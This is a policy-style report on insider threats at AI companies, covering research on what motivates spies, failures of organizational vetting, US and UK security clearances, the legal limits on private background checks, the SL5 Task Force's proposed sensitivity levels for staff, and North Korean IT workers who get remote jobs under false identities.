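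The earlier steps are much harder to use. In an unpublished 2010 analysis that Shaw and Sellers cite, 92% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they gave a foreign government protected information. These experiences included poor reviews and interpersonal problems, which most people with a long career have had. Without the same figure for loyal colleagues, the 92% figure is almost useless for judging risk.

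Shaw and Sellers also report that 80% of offenders in one study had drawn attention through lateness, arguments, security violations or similar conduct. Suppose 10 of a company's 5,000 employees will betray it, and eight of them behave this way. If 10% of the other 4,990 do too, managers will have concerns about roughly 507 people, 499 of whom will not betray the company. Shaw and Sellers themselves write that the ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established", and they offer the model as a way to decide which existing concerns to investigate first.

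Lists of predispositions can also mislead. Shaw and Sellers include gender identity disorder, a diagnosis American psychiatrists had already replaced, among Manning's predispositions without showing that it contributed to the leak. They also state that "Normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". That is hard to reconcile with coercion, since a kidnapper can force a stable employee to help.

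Shaw and Sellers suggest that intelligence officers could also use the model to score people in foreign institutions and judge who might agree to spy. A foreign service could do the same to an AI company's staff. An engineer who complains online about a blocked promotion and a large tax bill reveals two stressors to any recruiter who reads the post.

### What moved American spies

The largest body of data on motive comes from PERSEREC, a Pentagon research center founded after a run of spy arrests in 1985. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses the center's database of 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offenses. Coders worked mainly from press reports, books and other open sources. Herbig grouped the spies by when they began, because opportunities and reasons to spy depend on the era.

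Herbig reports that money fell from 45% to 28% between the 1980s group and the most recent one. Those are percentages of all recorded motives, and coders recorded more motives per person in the later period (2.0, up from 1.7). Dividing her counts by the number of people gives a clearer picture:

| Motive played some part | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
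|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 60% | 78% | 55% |
| Divided loyalties | 25% | 24% | 45% |
| Disgruntlement | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| Ingratiation (pleasing a friend, lover or handler) | 9% | 16% | 33% |
| Recognition | 3% | 9% | 27% |
| Thrills | 15% | 14% | 7% |
| Coercion | 10% | 3% | 3% |

Money was still a motive for more than half of the recent spies, but it was the only motive for just seven. Nine acted only from divided loyalties, which Herbig defines as putting another country or cause before the United States. Sixty-eight percent of the recent group received no payment. A company that looks for debts and unexplained wealth would therefore find little in many of these cases.

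Ties abroad also became more common. In the recent group, 58% had business, professional or personal connections in another country, compared with 18% of those who began before 1980. About a third of the recent group were naturalized citizens, but Herbig cautions against attributing the growth in divided loyalties to them alone, because the number of US-born spies with foreign connections also rose, from 6 to 19.

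These numbers don't show whether foreign ties make betrayal more likely. More people with such ties now hold sensitive jobs, as Herbig notes, so there would be more of them among spies even if they spied at the same rate as before. The recent group also includes more people whose offenses were leaks, export violations or acting as a foreign agent, and some of those offenses involve another country by definition. A more basic problem for AI companies is that everyone in the database is American, so it offers no evidence about how foreign nationals behave, although most arguments about AI security are about them.

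The findings on personal relationships probably carry over better. Of the spies in the recent group who were recruited, about 40% were recruited by family or friends rather than by an intelligence service. Many spies said they were just helping someone. Benjamin Bishop, a 59-year-old defense contractor in Hawaii, began by answering research questions for a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student, who became his lover, and ended up sending her classified information. An AI researcher whose partner or old classmate works at a rival laboratory could start sharing secrets in the same way, without deciding to steal anything.

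### Why organizations ignore what they know

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) focus on the employer rather than the insider. They wrote for managers of nuclear sites and collected failures from armies, banks, intelligence agencies and nuclear plants, partly through a 2011 workshop of specialists. They draw ten lessons, each about an assumption that managers should not make.

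| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Serious insider problems happen elsewhere | Two of Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards killed her in 1984 |
| Background checks solve the problem | Robbers seized bank managers' families in Northern Ireland to force the managers to help |
| Someone will act on red flags | Coworkers at US nuclear plants apparently never reported Sharif Mobley's talk of holy war |
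| Insiders don't conspire | Several insiders tried to steal 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium in Russia in 1998 |
| One strong safeguard is enough | Testers defeated all 120 types of tamper-evident seal they tried |
| Culture and grievances don't matter | Guards at the Y-12 uranium site in Tennessee ignored alarms while three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke in |
| Insiders can't get around security | Robert Hanssen, a Russian spy in the FBI, searched its database for his own name |
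| Staff follow the rules | A Y-12 security contractor told guards about mock attacks in advance |
| Only malicious insiders matter | A US Army scientist apparently mailed anthrax to revive interest in his field |
| Prevention is enough | Fukushima's operator planned little for an accident it thought practically impossible |

The anthrax case shows how an organization can have the relevant information and not use it. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores reached journalists and politicians. At least 22 people fell ill, and five died. Investigators eventually blamed Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the Army's main biodefense laboratory, who died in 2008 before any trial. Bunn and Sagan consider him the most likely sender. They think he probably did not mean to kill anyone and wanted to raise the profile of anthrax research and his own standing, motives that a search for sympathy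 with al-Qaeda would not have detected.

A court later ordered a panel of experts to examine Ivins's psychiatric history. According to CBS News' *Panel: Security Probe Missed Clues in Anthrax Case*, the panel found that he had left his psychiatric problems off the medical forms he filled in every year. He gave background investigators some clues, but they didn't follow them up, even though he had signed several waivers giving them access to his medical records. The laboratory had relied on Ivins to report his own problems, much as Google relied on Ding to disclose his outside companies.

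The panel knew in hindsight which man's file to read. Other scientists with similar histories presumably did their jobs without harming anyone, and Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) notes that no panel member believed in a "bioterrorist profile". The case therefore supports checking unexplained details in an employee's declaration, but not removing everyone who admits to depression. If a company did that, employees would soon stop disclosing depression.

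Sometimes nobody has an incentive to raise a problem that everyone can see. Army Major Nidal Hasan, a psychiatrist, defended suicide bombing to colleagues for years before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. According to Bunn and Sagan, nobody stopped him because removing an officer took a lot of work, the Army was short of psychiatrists, and Hasan was about to transfer to another base anyway. Some officers also worried that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look discriminatory. Two FBI-led teams each thought the other was watching his emails to an extremist cleric.

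Most of this could also happen at an AI company. A manager may hesitate to report a star researcher whom the company can't replace before the next training run, or to report a foreign colleague for fear of appearing prejudiced. Bunn and Sagan collected only failures, but their point about incentives doesn't depend on how often managers handle such warnings well. A company can check its own incentives by asking what a manager would lose by making a report.

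### Staff who act from conviction

AI companies employ many people with strong views about how their work will affect the world. An engineer who thinks powerful models should belong to everyone might publish a model's weights. Another who thinks the company is reckless might give internal research to a journalist or a government. Neither would need a bribe or a job offer to act, and either might believe it is worse to keep the material secret than to leak it.

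There is little evidence of how often insiders act from beliefs about AI. None of the six cases in the previous section involves an allegation of this motive. *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain*, a 2023 forum post, applies general insider-threat advice to AI laboratories. A reader commented that the underlying risk is higher because some staff will always disagree with their employer about releasing models openly. That is a reasonable opinion, but disagreement is common in research and rarely leads to theft.

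Espionage is the closest comparison for insiders who act on principle. Walter Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for three decades without pay, out of commitment to its revolution. Ana Montes, the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading Cuba analyst, reported to Cuba for 17 years and told the court she had "felt morally obligated" to help the island. People like these may show fewer of the signs in the critical-path model, because they don't need to be in debt or angry about a promotion. The comparison is limited, because they secretly served a foreign intelligence service, whereas someone who publishes model weights on principle may act once and openly.

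A recruiter can also pretend to represent a cause or country the target supports. Herbig describes how Tai Shen Kuo, who was collecting information for China, let a Pentagon weapons analyst believe it was going to Taiwan. A foreign intelligence service could similarly approach a worried AI researcher in the name of a safety group or a friendly government.

Screening staff for their opinions would be a poor response, because it would flag the people most likely to point out dangers and teach everyone else to keep quiet. Some disclosures are also lawful whistleblowing, not insider harm. Bunn and Sagan recommend complaint procedures that employees believe lead to action, and the forum post recommends clear rules on reporting and confidentiality. These measures would not stop a determined ideologue, but they give someone with a serious objection an alternative to copying files.

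### What colleagues stop seeing when a team is dispersed

Much of this research assumes that people work near each other. In the CERT cases where Moore and colleagues could identify who discovered the theft, 72% of the discoverers were non-technical employees. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of attacks on financial firms in which someone besides the attacker knew specific details of the plan in 31% of cases. In 64% of those cases, or about a fifth of all the attacks, the people who knew included coworkers.

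People on a dispersed team are less likely to notice warning signs that are easiest to see in person, such as drinking, exhaustion, sudden wealth or a quarrel. They may not know that a colleague is in another country or has a visitor sitting beside the laptop. They also miss the informal talk in which people mention a divorce or a job offer. Missed deadlines, hostile messages and strange login times remain visible, although unusual hours are a weaker warning sign when a team covers ten time zones.

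ASIS International, an association of security professionals, names five standard CERT practices that are harder to carry out when staff are dispersed. They include responding to disruptive behavior, managing problems in the work environment and establishing what normal behavior looks like. Nobody at the company may ever have observed how a new remote employee normally behaves.

There is little evidence on the size of the loss. INSA's *Managing Insider Threats in a Remote Work Environment* (2021) drew on interviews with experts about the pandemic. MITRE's *FITRE*, a study of whether insider-threat indicators work for remote staff, identified how remote work is likely to affect risk at different stages of an attack and recommended further research. Both offer informed judgments about which signs weaken, but a company can't use them to estimate how many insiders it would miss. Only 15% of the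 thieves in the CERT data attacked remotely, but those cases date from 2011 or earlier, when far fewer people worked from home.

How much warning a company loses when staff work remotely also depends on whether colleagues would have acted on the signs. Mobley's coworkers heard him in person and apparently told nobody, and Hasan's superiors wrote him good reviews. If office staff report little of what they notice, moving them home removes fewer useful warnings than it seems. A company could compare how many concerns colleagues raise per 1,000 employees in office-based and dispersed teams. It would still need to investigate a sample from each, because a low number could mean that a team has few problems or that nobody sees them.

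## Security clearances and private vetting

A security clearance means that a government has investigated a person and decided they may see classified information. AI companies can't grant clearances, and most of what they want to protect isn't classified. Still, people who design vetting for AI staff borrow heavily from the clearance system, and its long record is the best available evidence of what vetting can do.

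### How a US clearance works

People can't apply for a US security clearance on their own. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes up to six steps, beginning with sponsorship. A government agency or cleared contractor must sponsor the person for a job that requires classified information. An AI company without classified work therefore can't obtain clearances for its staff, even if its model weights are very valuable.

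The applicant then fills in a questionnaire, usually still Standard Form 86 (SF-86), which asks about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drugs and arrests. Lying on it is a federal crime. After some database checks, the agency may grant an interim clearance while the full investigation continues.

The depth of an investigation depends on how much damage the person could do in the job. The US government is merging five investigation tiers into three. According to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* (2026), a trade-press guide, Secret clearances move from Tier 3 to a new moderate tier, and Top Secret clearances from Tier 5 to a high tier. Investigators check records and, for more sensitive jobs, interview the applicant and people who know them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts more than 95% of these investigations.

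An official called an adjudicator decides the case using 13 guidelines. The law firm Compass Rose Legal Group lists them as allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. DCSA's *The Adjudicative Process* (2021) describes the decision as a "whole-person" judgment that weighs favorable and unfavorable information from the past and present. For example, an old debt that an applicant is paying off counts against them less than one they hid.

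A 1995 presidential order requires evidence that a person seeking a security clearance has ten qualities, including US citizenship, loyalty, honesty and sound judgment. According to a review of the guidelines that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released in 2016, investigators can verify only citizenship directly and have to infer the other nine from behavior. Because nobody can directly answer whether someone is loyal, the guidelines direct investigators to questions they can answer, such as those about debts and relatives.

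Applicants who are refused a clearance can often appeal, though the procedure varies by agency. A defense contractor's employee typically receives written reasons, can reply, and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. Courts will check whether the agency followed its procedures, but since the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* they have generally declined to review whether the refusal was justified.

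Even with a clearance, people need a reason to see each piece of classified information, a requirement officials call need to know. The government used to reinvestigate cleared people every five to ten years, but it now relies on continuous vetting, which runs automated checks for terrorism links, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit problems and changes in public records, along with information specific to the agency. In May, DCSA (2026) announced that contractors' cleared staff must also update their questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level.

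### Waiting times and backlog

Contractors' employees wait about eight months for a first Top Secret clearance. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reports the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's latest average as 243 days: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. A first Secret clearance takes 197 days, including 117 after the investigation ends. The government's targets for the whole process are 75 days for high-risk positions and 40 for moderate-risk ones.

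These averages cannot be compared with most older figures, because officials used to leave out the slowest tenth of cases. By the old method, investigations have become faster. The Performance Accountability Council oversees vetting reform, and its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) shows that the investigation stage for high-risk positions shortened from 157 days in mid-2025 to 67 in spring 2026. Contractors' complaints now center on the decision stage. At a March meeting of NISPPAC (2026), the committee where government and industry discuss contractor security, an industry member asked DCSA why decisions were taking longer.

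DCSA's backlog fell from 259,000 cases in late 2024 to 101,000 in early 2026, then rose to 121,000 by the end of June. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives more than 152,000 for the same quarter, and neither source explains the difference. The supplement attributes part of the rise to continuous vetting. Alerts that needed an investigator tripled in one quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000. Automated checks take little effort to run, but investigators still have to find out what these alerts mean, and an unresolved alert can stop a contractor's employee from moving to a new project.

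All these numbers deserve some caution. *What DCSA Actually Does*, another trade-press guide, reports that in December 2025 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found 86% of agencies' data on vetting times inaccurate and a third of it off by more than 20%.

The council estimates that about 80% of workers start after a preliminary check, before the final decision, although only about half of agencies supplied data. AI companies would face strong pressure to let staff start early too, because their research can change a great deal in eight months.

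### What non-citizens can obtain

The 1995 order limits clearances to US citizens. Naturalized and dual citizens are eligible, though adjudicators will look at their foreign ties. Permanent residents are not eligible, no matter how long they have lived in the US.

The exception is a Limited Access Authorization, which lets an agency give a non-citizen with special expertise access to classified information for a particular project if it has a compelling reason. The information can't be more sensitive than what the United States would release to that person's country, and investigators must be able to examine the previous ten years of the person's life. Contractors' staff can get access only up to the Secret level. A Chinese citizen would in practice get no access, because the United States doesn't share such material with China. Thiergart's impression is that an extremely high share of AI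 companies' technical staff aren't US citizens. If that is right, the current clearance system is closed to much of the workforce that companies would want to vet.

Britain relies more on where people have lived. Its main levels are:

| UK level | What it allows | Usual UK residence |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard | Ordinary government work; checks identity, right to work, recent jobs and unspent convictions, and is not formally a clearance | No fixed period |
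| Counter-Terrorist Check | Work close to people or sites that terrorists might target | 3 years |
| Security Check (SC) | Regular access to SECRET material, and occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET | 5 years |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular unsupervised access to TOP SECRET material | 10 years |

The residence periods are guidelines, and officials can make exceptions. As in the United States, the person needs a sponsor. Some posts are open only to British citizens, but the clearance levels generally aren't. A French engineer who has lived in London for six years can hold an SC clearance if a government contract requires one.

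Residence rules, unlike citizenship rules, account for the difficulty of investigating someone's life abroad. Investigators can check tax and court records and talk to neighbors and employers much more easily in their own country. A US citizen who spent the past decade overseas meets the citizenship requirement but may be harder to investigate than a foreigner who has spent their whole adult life in Ohio. Britain's approach is therefore a better test of how well officials can investigate an applicant, but not of the applicant's loyalties.

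Britain also expects contractors to keep monitoring staff after the government clears them. The Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance* (2021) sets standards for companies on ongoing personnel security, monitoring and security culture, as well as on screening before vetting.

### Fuchs, Snowden and Teixeira

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and Communist, fled to Britain in 1933. British security officials had reports of his politics but cleared him for secret atomic research in 1941, when the project badly needed physicists. He began passing information to the Soviet Union that year. At the end of 1943 he went to the United States with a British team and later worked at Los Alamos, where scientists were designing the first atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, accepted Britain's assurance that it had vetted the team and didn't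 order a separate investigation. Fuchs gave the Soviets details of the plutonium bomb. He confessed in 1950, after American codebreakers had read Soviet messages that pointed to him.

Groves accepted Britain's clearance of Fuchs without seeing the file behind it. An AI company does something similar when it accepts a foreign contractor's word that staff "passed a background check". A separate American check might not have caught Fuchs, since the useful records were in Europe. But the Americans could at least have learned that Britain had weighed reports that Fuchs was a Communist against its shortage of physicists, and decided whether they would have made the same choice.

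Edward Snowden held a Top Secret clearance when he copied a huge number of files as a National Security Agency contractor in Hawaii and gave them to journalists in 2013. He has publicly said he was the source, and US prosecutors charged him with espionage and theft, but he lives in Russia and has not been tried. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that government reviewers had found gaps in his 2011 background investigation. The investigators had not verified his account of an earlier security violation, and they had gathered little from anyone except his mother and his girlfriend. A fuller investigation might have raised questions about his judgment, but it could hardly have revealed his decision to leak, which he says grew out of what he later saw at work.

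Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard technician in Massachusetts, posted Top Secret material about the war in Ukraine and other subjects in an online chat group. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and received 15 years in prison. His school had suspended him in 2018 over remarks about weapons, and the local police had refused him a firearms permit, but he obtained a clearance in 2021. The Air Force's inspector general later found that his commanders never learned what the background investigation had turned up. His supervisors caught him reading intelligence he didn't need and taking notes on it, and some deliberately did not report everything they knew.

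The vetting failed differently in each case. Britain knew about Fuchs's past and took the risk, Snowden's investigators failed to ask some questions, and the people who knew Teixeira's history and those who saw his behavior didn't combine their information. Both Snowden and Teixeira also had computer access far beyond what their jobs required, which no background investigation could have corrected. The ODNI review acknowledges that adjudicators can't be expected to keep out everyone who will later break the government's trust, so it considers other layers of security essential.

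### Whom vetting keeps out

Three famous failures are poor evidence that vetting doesn't work, because its successes can't be observed. When an adjudicator denies someone a clearance, that person never gets access to the secrets, so nobody can find out whether they would have stolen them. No study has measured how many spies the clearance system has stopped, and a proper test would require giving secrets to a random sample of rejected applicants.

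There is slightly more evidence on how many people vetting excludes. In the 2010s, some US intelligence agencies reported to Congress that they refused well under 1% of applicants, while others reported refusing several percent. These rates omit everyone who withdrew or never applied. The Performance Accountability Council writes that many otherwise qualified candidates have given up on government work because of the vetting process, but it gives no number and says it needs better data.

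AI companies have published nothing comparable. Nobody outside them knows how many applicants their checks reject, how many researchers decline a job because of intrusive questions, or whether foreign applicants drop out more often. Anyone who proposes clearance-style vetting for these companies, or opposes it because it would drive away talent, is guessing at how much talent the companies would lose.

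### What a private employer cannot see or demand

A company can ask the same questions as the SF-86, but it can't search intelligence files for an applicant's name or see a government's border records. A check on foreign travel like the one in continuous vetting might have led Google to question Linwei Ding's months in China. Hiding a foreign contact from the government can also lead to prosecution, while hiding it from a company mostly puts the job at risk.

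Employers also have less freedom to act on a suspicion. They must be able to defend a rejection under employment law, including laws against nationality discrimination, and courts don't defer to their decisions as they do to clearance decisions.

In the US, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an employer that buys a background report from another firm to tell the applicant in a separate document and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must provide a copy and a summary of the person's rights. Federal agencies can withhold this notice in some national security investigations, but companies can't. The act also bars reports from including arrests more than seven years old that didn't lead to conviction, except for jobs that pay $75,000 or more, as most AI engineering jobs do.

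California is stricter. Its Fair Chance Act makes most employers wait until they have made a conditional offer before asking about criminal history. The state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act keeps convictions more than seven years old out of most reports, requires the employer to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, and lets the applicant request the report. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites Senate testimony by Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage. Lyons argued that these disclosure rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't go to the person it is about.

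Lyons has a point, since a recruited spy who saw the report would learn what the company suspects. But the right to see it protects many more people who aren't spies, such as an applicant wrongly matched to a database record for somebody with the same name. This mistake is especially likely when a name has several spellings in the Latin alphabet. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes that Congress override the state procedures only for defined sensitive AI jobs. Fewer people would then lose the protection, but an innocent applicant for one of those jobs would still have no way to correct the error.

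The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers to require, request or suggest a lie-detector test. An employer can ask an employee to take one while investigating a specific theft or similar loss, if the employee had access to the property and the employer has reasonable grounds to suspect them. It can't dismiss the employee on the result alone. The federal government is exempt, and it can also test some contractors' staff who do intelligence work.

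Companies lose little security from this ban on polygraph tests. In 2003 a committee of the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included ten spies. Even if the test were more accurate than the committee thought likely in practice, a threshold that caught eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. Raising the threshold so that only about 40 innocent people failed would let eight of the spies pass. Ana Montes passed a polygraph while she was spying for Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency.

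Records from abroad are the weakest part of private screening. A US background-check firm can search county court records but can't search court records in most other countries. Police forces often give a criminal-record certificate only to the person it concerns, so the employer has to trust a document the applicant supplies. A former employer may have closed or may confirm only employment dates, and privacy law may prevent it from saying more. Inquiries can also do harm, because a call to a former university in an authoritarian country could reveal to the country's security service that a graduate is about to join a frontier AI company.

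A clean report on someone who grew up abroad may mean only that the screening firm found no records. Counting missing records against candidates would penalize them for where they have lived, but ignoring the gap would let an invented history pass as easily as a real one. The company needs to know which years of a person's life somebody independently checked, which a simple "clear" doesn't show.

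### The SL5 Task Force's two paths

The most detailed plan for vetting at AI companies comes from the SL5 Task Force. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), first drafted in March, aims to protect models against the top-priority operations of the most capable states, which can spend years cultivating or planting an employee. In a later revision, the task force's *Personnel Screening* proposes two ways to vet the people with the most sensitive access.

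The first is a formal partnership in which the government investigates AI staff and decides on their access under its existing clearance authority. The Task Force considers this the stronger option, but it may require new law because clearances cover classified information, and model weights are private property that the government hasn't classified. Some help could come sooner, since a June 2026 presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, lists personnel vetting as help that agencies may offer AI companies. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* suggests that agencies keep the sensitive intelligence and send the company only a recommendation about access. The company would then know as little about the reasons as Groves knew about Fuchs, and a rejected researcher might have no stated reasons to challenge.

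The second path is the Sensitivity Levels Framework, which companies could run without government participation. It assigns each position a level from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on the position's access to the most important models and to critical security systems. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form that uses only sources a private employer may lawfully consult.

| Level | What the draft adds |
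|---|---|
| SenL-1, ordinary corporate access | Private SF-86, confidentiality agreement, acceptance of monitoring, periodic criminal-record checks and account audits |
| SenL-2 | The same kinds of agreement and monitoring as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts; restrictions on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the person and with references; notice of travel; acceptance that sensitive actions need two people |
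| SenL-5, custodians of model weights | Special rules for custodians, close monitoring of sensitive systems, restrictions after leaving the company |

The company rescreens SenL-1 staff every 18 months, and the interval shortens to 13 months at SenL-5. It also rescreens people who move to a more sensitive role or whose monitoring raises a concern. A company with 5,000 employees would have to rescreen at least 3,300 of them a year, even if all were at the lowest level. That is a lot of work for staff with ordinary access. The government asks holders of Top Secret clearances for a new questionnaire only every five years, because its automated checks continue in between. A company would search more often, but its searches would be weaker than the government's.

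Thiergart and colleagues require at least one SenL-5 staff member to take part whenever two people approve an operation on the weights. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the protected rooms unescorted (even SenL-4 staff need an escort), and two authorized people must be present at all times. In the March draft, these rooms include every place from which staff can reach the secure network, so a company that moved 300 researchers onto it would have to raise most of them to SenL-5 or provide many escorts. The revised screening rule is far more workable because it covers unescorted access only to "weight enclaves", the isolated systems that hold the models.

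The restrictions after leaving would be hard to enforce in California, where most of these companies are based. Courts there refuse to enforce nearly all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a departing custodian could go straight to a rival. The company could still forbid the custodian to disclose its secrets.

The SL5 Task Force describes the SenL levels as the strongest feasible private approximation of a clearance, but doubts that private vetting is enough against the states it has in mind. In its *Open Questions*, it also asks how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard, and whether close monitoring is feasible in US states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois. These gaps affect much of the workforce. If a scheme could fully vet only Americans who have always lived in the US, companies would have to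 improvise for many of their researchers.

### A researcher in London

Suppose an Indian citizen works in the London office of a US AI company. She moved there three years ago, after four years at a company in Singapore. She studies what happens inside trained models and wants direct access to the weights of the newest one.

She can't hold a US clearance, and she can't get a Limited Access Authorization because her work isn't part of a classified project. She has lived in Britain long enough for a Counter-Terrorist Check, but that mainly screens for links to terrorism. An SC clearance would be more relevant, but she will normally have to wait another two years for one. Even then, she would need a sponsor with government work for her to do, and officials would tell the company only whether she had passed.

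The company can still confirm her degree, speak to former managers in Singapore and interview her references. It can also ask her for police certificates from India and Singapore and obtain a basic British criminal-record check, which shows only unspent convictions. UK data protection law requires each of these checks to be necessary and proportionate. Her consent alone is a weak legal basis, because an employee can't easily refuse her employer.

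*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends a further check, taken from US arms-export rules, for people with sensitive access. The employer looks for "substantive contacts" with countries of concern, such as regular travel there, business ties or continuing contact with their officials. These questions are fairer and more informative than a rule based on someone's passport because they deal with the person's own conduct and connections, though the answers would still come mostly from the person being vetted.

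After the vetting, the company would know that her education and career are real and that people who worked with her trust her. It wouldn't know whether a foreign intelligence service had approached her in Singapore, or had approached an American colleague in San Francisco, though it could check more of the colleague's past.

The company may not need to settle the question for her job. Under the SL5 draft, even trusted staff can't write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave. Researchers prepare experiments outside it, and the company tests and signs the code before it runs on the model. She could do most of her research this way at SenL-3 or SenL-4 and receive the results without holding a copy of the weights. If a task required someone to enter the enclave, a SenL-5 custodian could escort her or do the task for her. The company should make her a custodian only if the job needs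 one in London, and only after deciding how it will make up for the years that nobody has independently checked.

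## Remote hiring under false identities

A background check investigates the person whose name is on the application. If the applicant has stolen or borrowed that name, the company gets an accurate report about somebody else. North Korea's government exploits this by directing thousands of programmers to take remote jobs at Western companies under false identities and hand over most of their pay. Officials call them North Korean IT workers, and they are the best-documented planted hires in the technology industry.

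### How the scheme works

The worker first needs an identity that an American employer will accept. Some workers buy stolen identities, and others pay Americans to lend their names. According to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*, Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian broker, sold stolen American identities that helped workers get jobs at 40 US companies, and he received 60 months in prison.

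After a video interview, the company ships a laptop to an address in the United States. A paid helper, whom officials call a facilitator, keeps the laptop connected at home, often beside laptops from other companies, in an arrangement known as a "laptop farm". The worker controls the laptop from abroad, often China or Russia, but it reaches the employer's systems through an ordinary American internet connection.

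The employer pays the wages into an account controlled by a facilitator or opened in the false name. Facilitators then send most of the money overseas, some of it as cryptocurrency. The US Treasury has accused two Russians of each laundering about $3.5 million for a North Korean shell company, according to Greig's *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (2026). The North Korean government keeps an estimated 85–90% of the revenue, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026).

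That notice, from October 2026, also describes how the scheme has adapted to better checks by employers. Workers now pay Americans to appear on camera, sit through interviews, and provide fingerprints or urine samples. Some pass the job itself to freelancers, usually in or near Pakistan, India or Nigeria, for a fraction of the salary, so the employer might never deal directly with a North Korean.

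### Scale

Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm from her home in Arizona. The workers she helped used 68 stolen identities to get jobs at 309 US companies, including an aerospace manufacturer and a major television network. FBI agents found more than 90 laptops in her house in October 2023, and she had shipped another 49 devices abroad. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison. The scheme's $17 million in revenue averages about $55,000 per company, less than many US programmers earn in a year, so many of the jobs probably didn't last long.

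Other facilitators ran similar operations. The figures below for the newest case come from Greig (2026), *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*. The rest come from the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* and its similarly titled announcement of May 2026.

| Facilitators | US companies affected | Money involved | Legal position |
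|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | 309 | Over $17 million | 102 months in prison |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | Over 100 | Over $5 million | 108 and 92 months |
| Erick Ntekereze Prince and others | Over 64 | About $943,000 in wages | 18 months for Prince |
| Matthew Knoot | At least 4 | Over $250,000 in wages | 18 months |
| Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena | About 70 | Over $3 million, allegedly | Charged in 2026; no conviction |

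These cases add up to about $26 million over several years. The US Treasury estimates that the schemes earned nearly $800 million in 2024 alone, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Even if much of that came from outside the United States, prosecutors have probably brought cases against only a small part of the business.

Laptop farms also seem to be getting smaller. In June 2025 the Justice Department reported that searches of 21 sites had yielded about 137 laptops, six or seven per site. Raids on more than 40 Texas homes in September 2026 yielded 187 laptops and other devices, fewer than five per home. This fits the FBI's account that the workers now spread their laptops over more homes so that they lose fewer jobs in each raid.

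Most attempts to get hired fail. Material Security, a company that monitors other organizations' email and files, tracked 2,429 suspected North Korean personas over a year. *Suspected North Korean IT workers reached onboarding at companies with open data* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 1,100 of them reached an interview and 27, about one in 90 of those tracked, reached onboarding (the paperwork and computer setup around a new hire's first day). The true success rate could be higher, because Material couldn't count the personas that nobody suspected.

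### Wage fraud, data theft and extortion

In the simplest cases, the worker does the job and the company pays for it. Even then, the company has unknowingly broken sanctions and may be liable. It also has to find out what the worker accessed. Knoot's victims paid about $250,000 in wages and then more than $500,000 to audit and repair their systems.

Some workers also steal. Between January and April 2024, someone overseas used a laptop from the Wang scheme to take export-controlled military technical data from a defense contractor in California. An indictment in Georgia accuses two workers of stealing over $900,000 in cryptocurrency from their employers. Others have threatened to publish company data unless they receive a large payment, according to the FBI notice.

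Sources differ on how common data theft is. Okta, which sells login and identity software, describes money as the main purpose and espionage and extortion as outliers. The FBI says the workers "almost always" take data, because most must record their screens to prove to their supervisors that they are working. Both can be right, since a worker who only wants the salary still sends supervisors abroad a video of every document they open. At an AI company, a recording like that could include a training recipe, though it couldn't hold terabytes of model weights.

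### AI companies as targets

No confirmed case at a frontier AI company is public. The closest is the case of the California defense contractor, which develops AI-powered equipment. However, The Record reports that Okta saw a "marked" increase in attempts by workers using false identities to get jobs at AI companies or in AI-focused roles.

The lack of a public case at a frontier AI company is weak evidence that these companies have kept North Korean IT workers out. Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025) reports that nearly every Fortune 500 company has hired one and that few will discuss it because of embarrassment and legal uncertainty. *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* (Alger, August 2026) reports that an unnamed federal agency also hired one.

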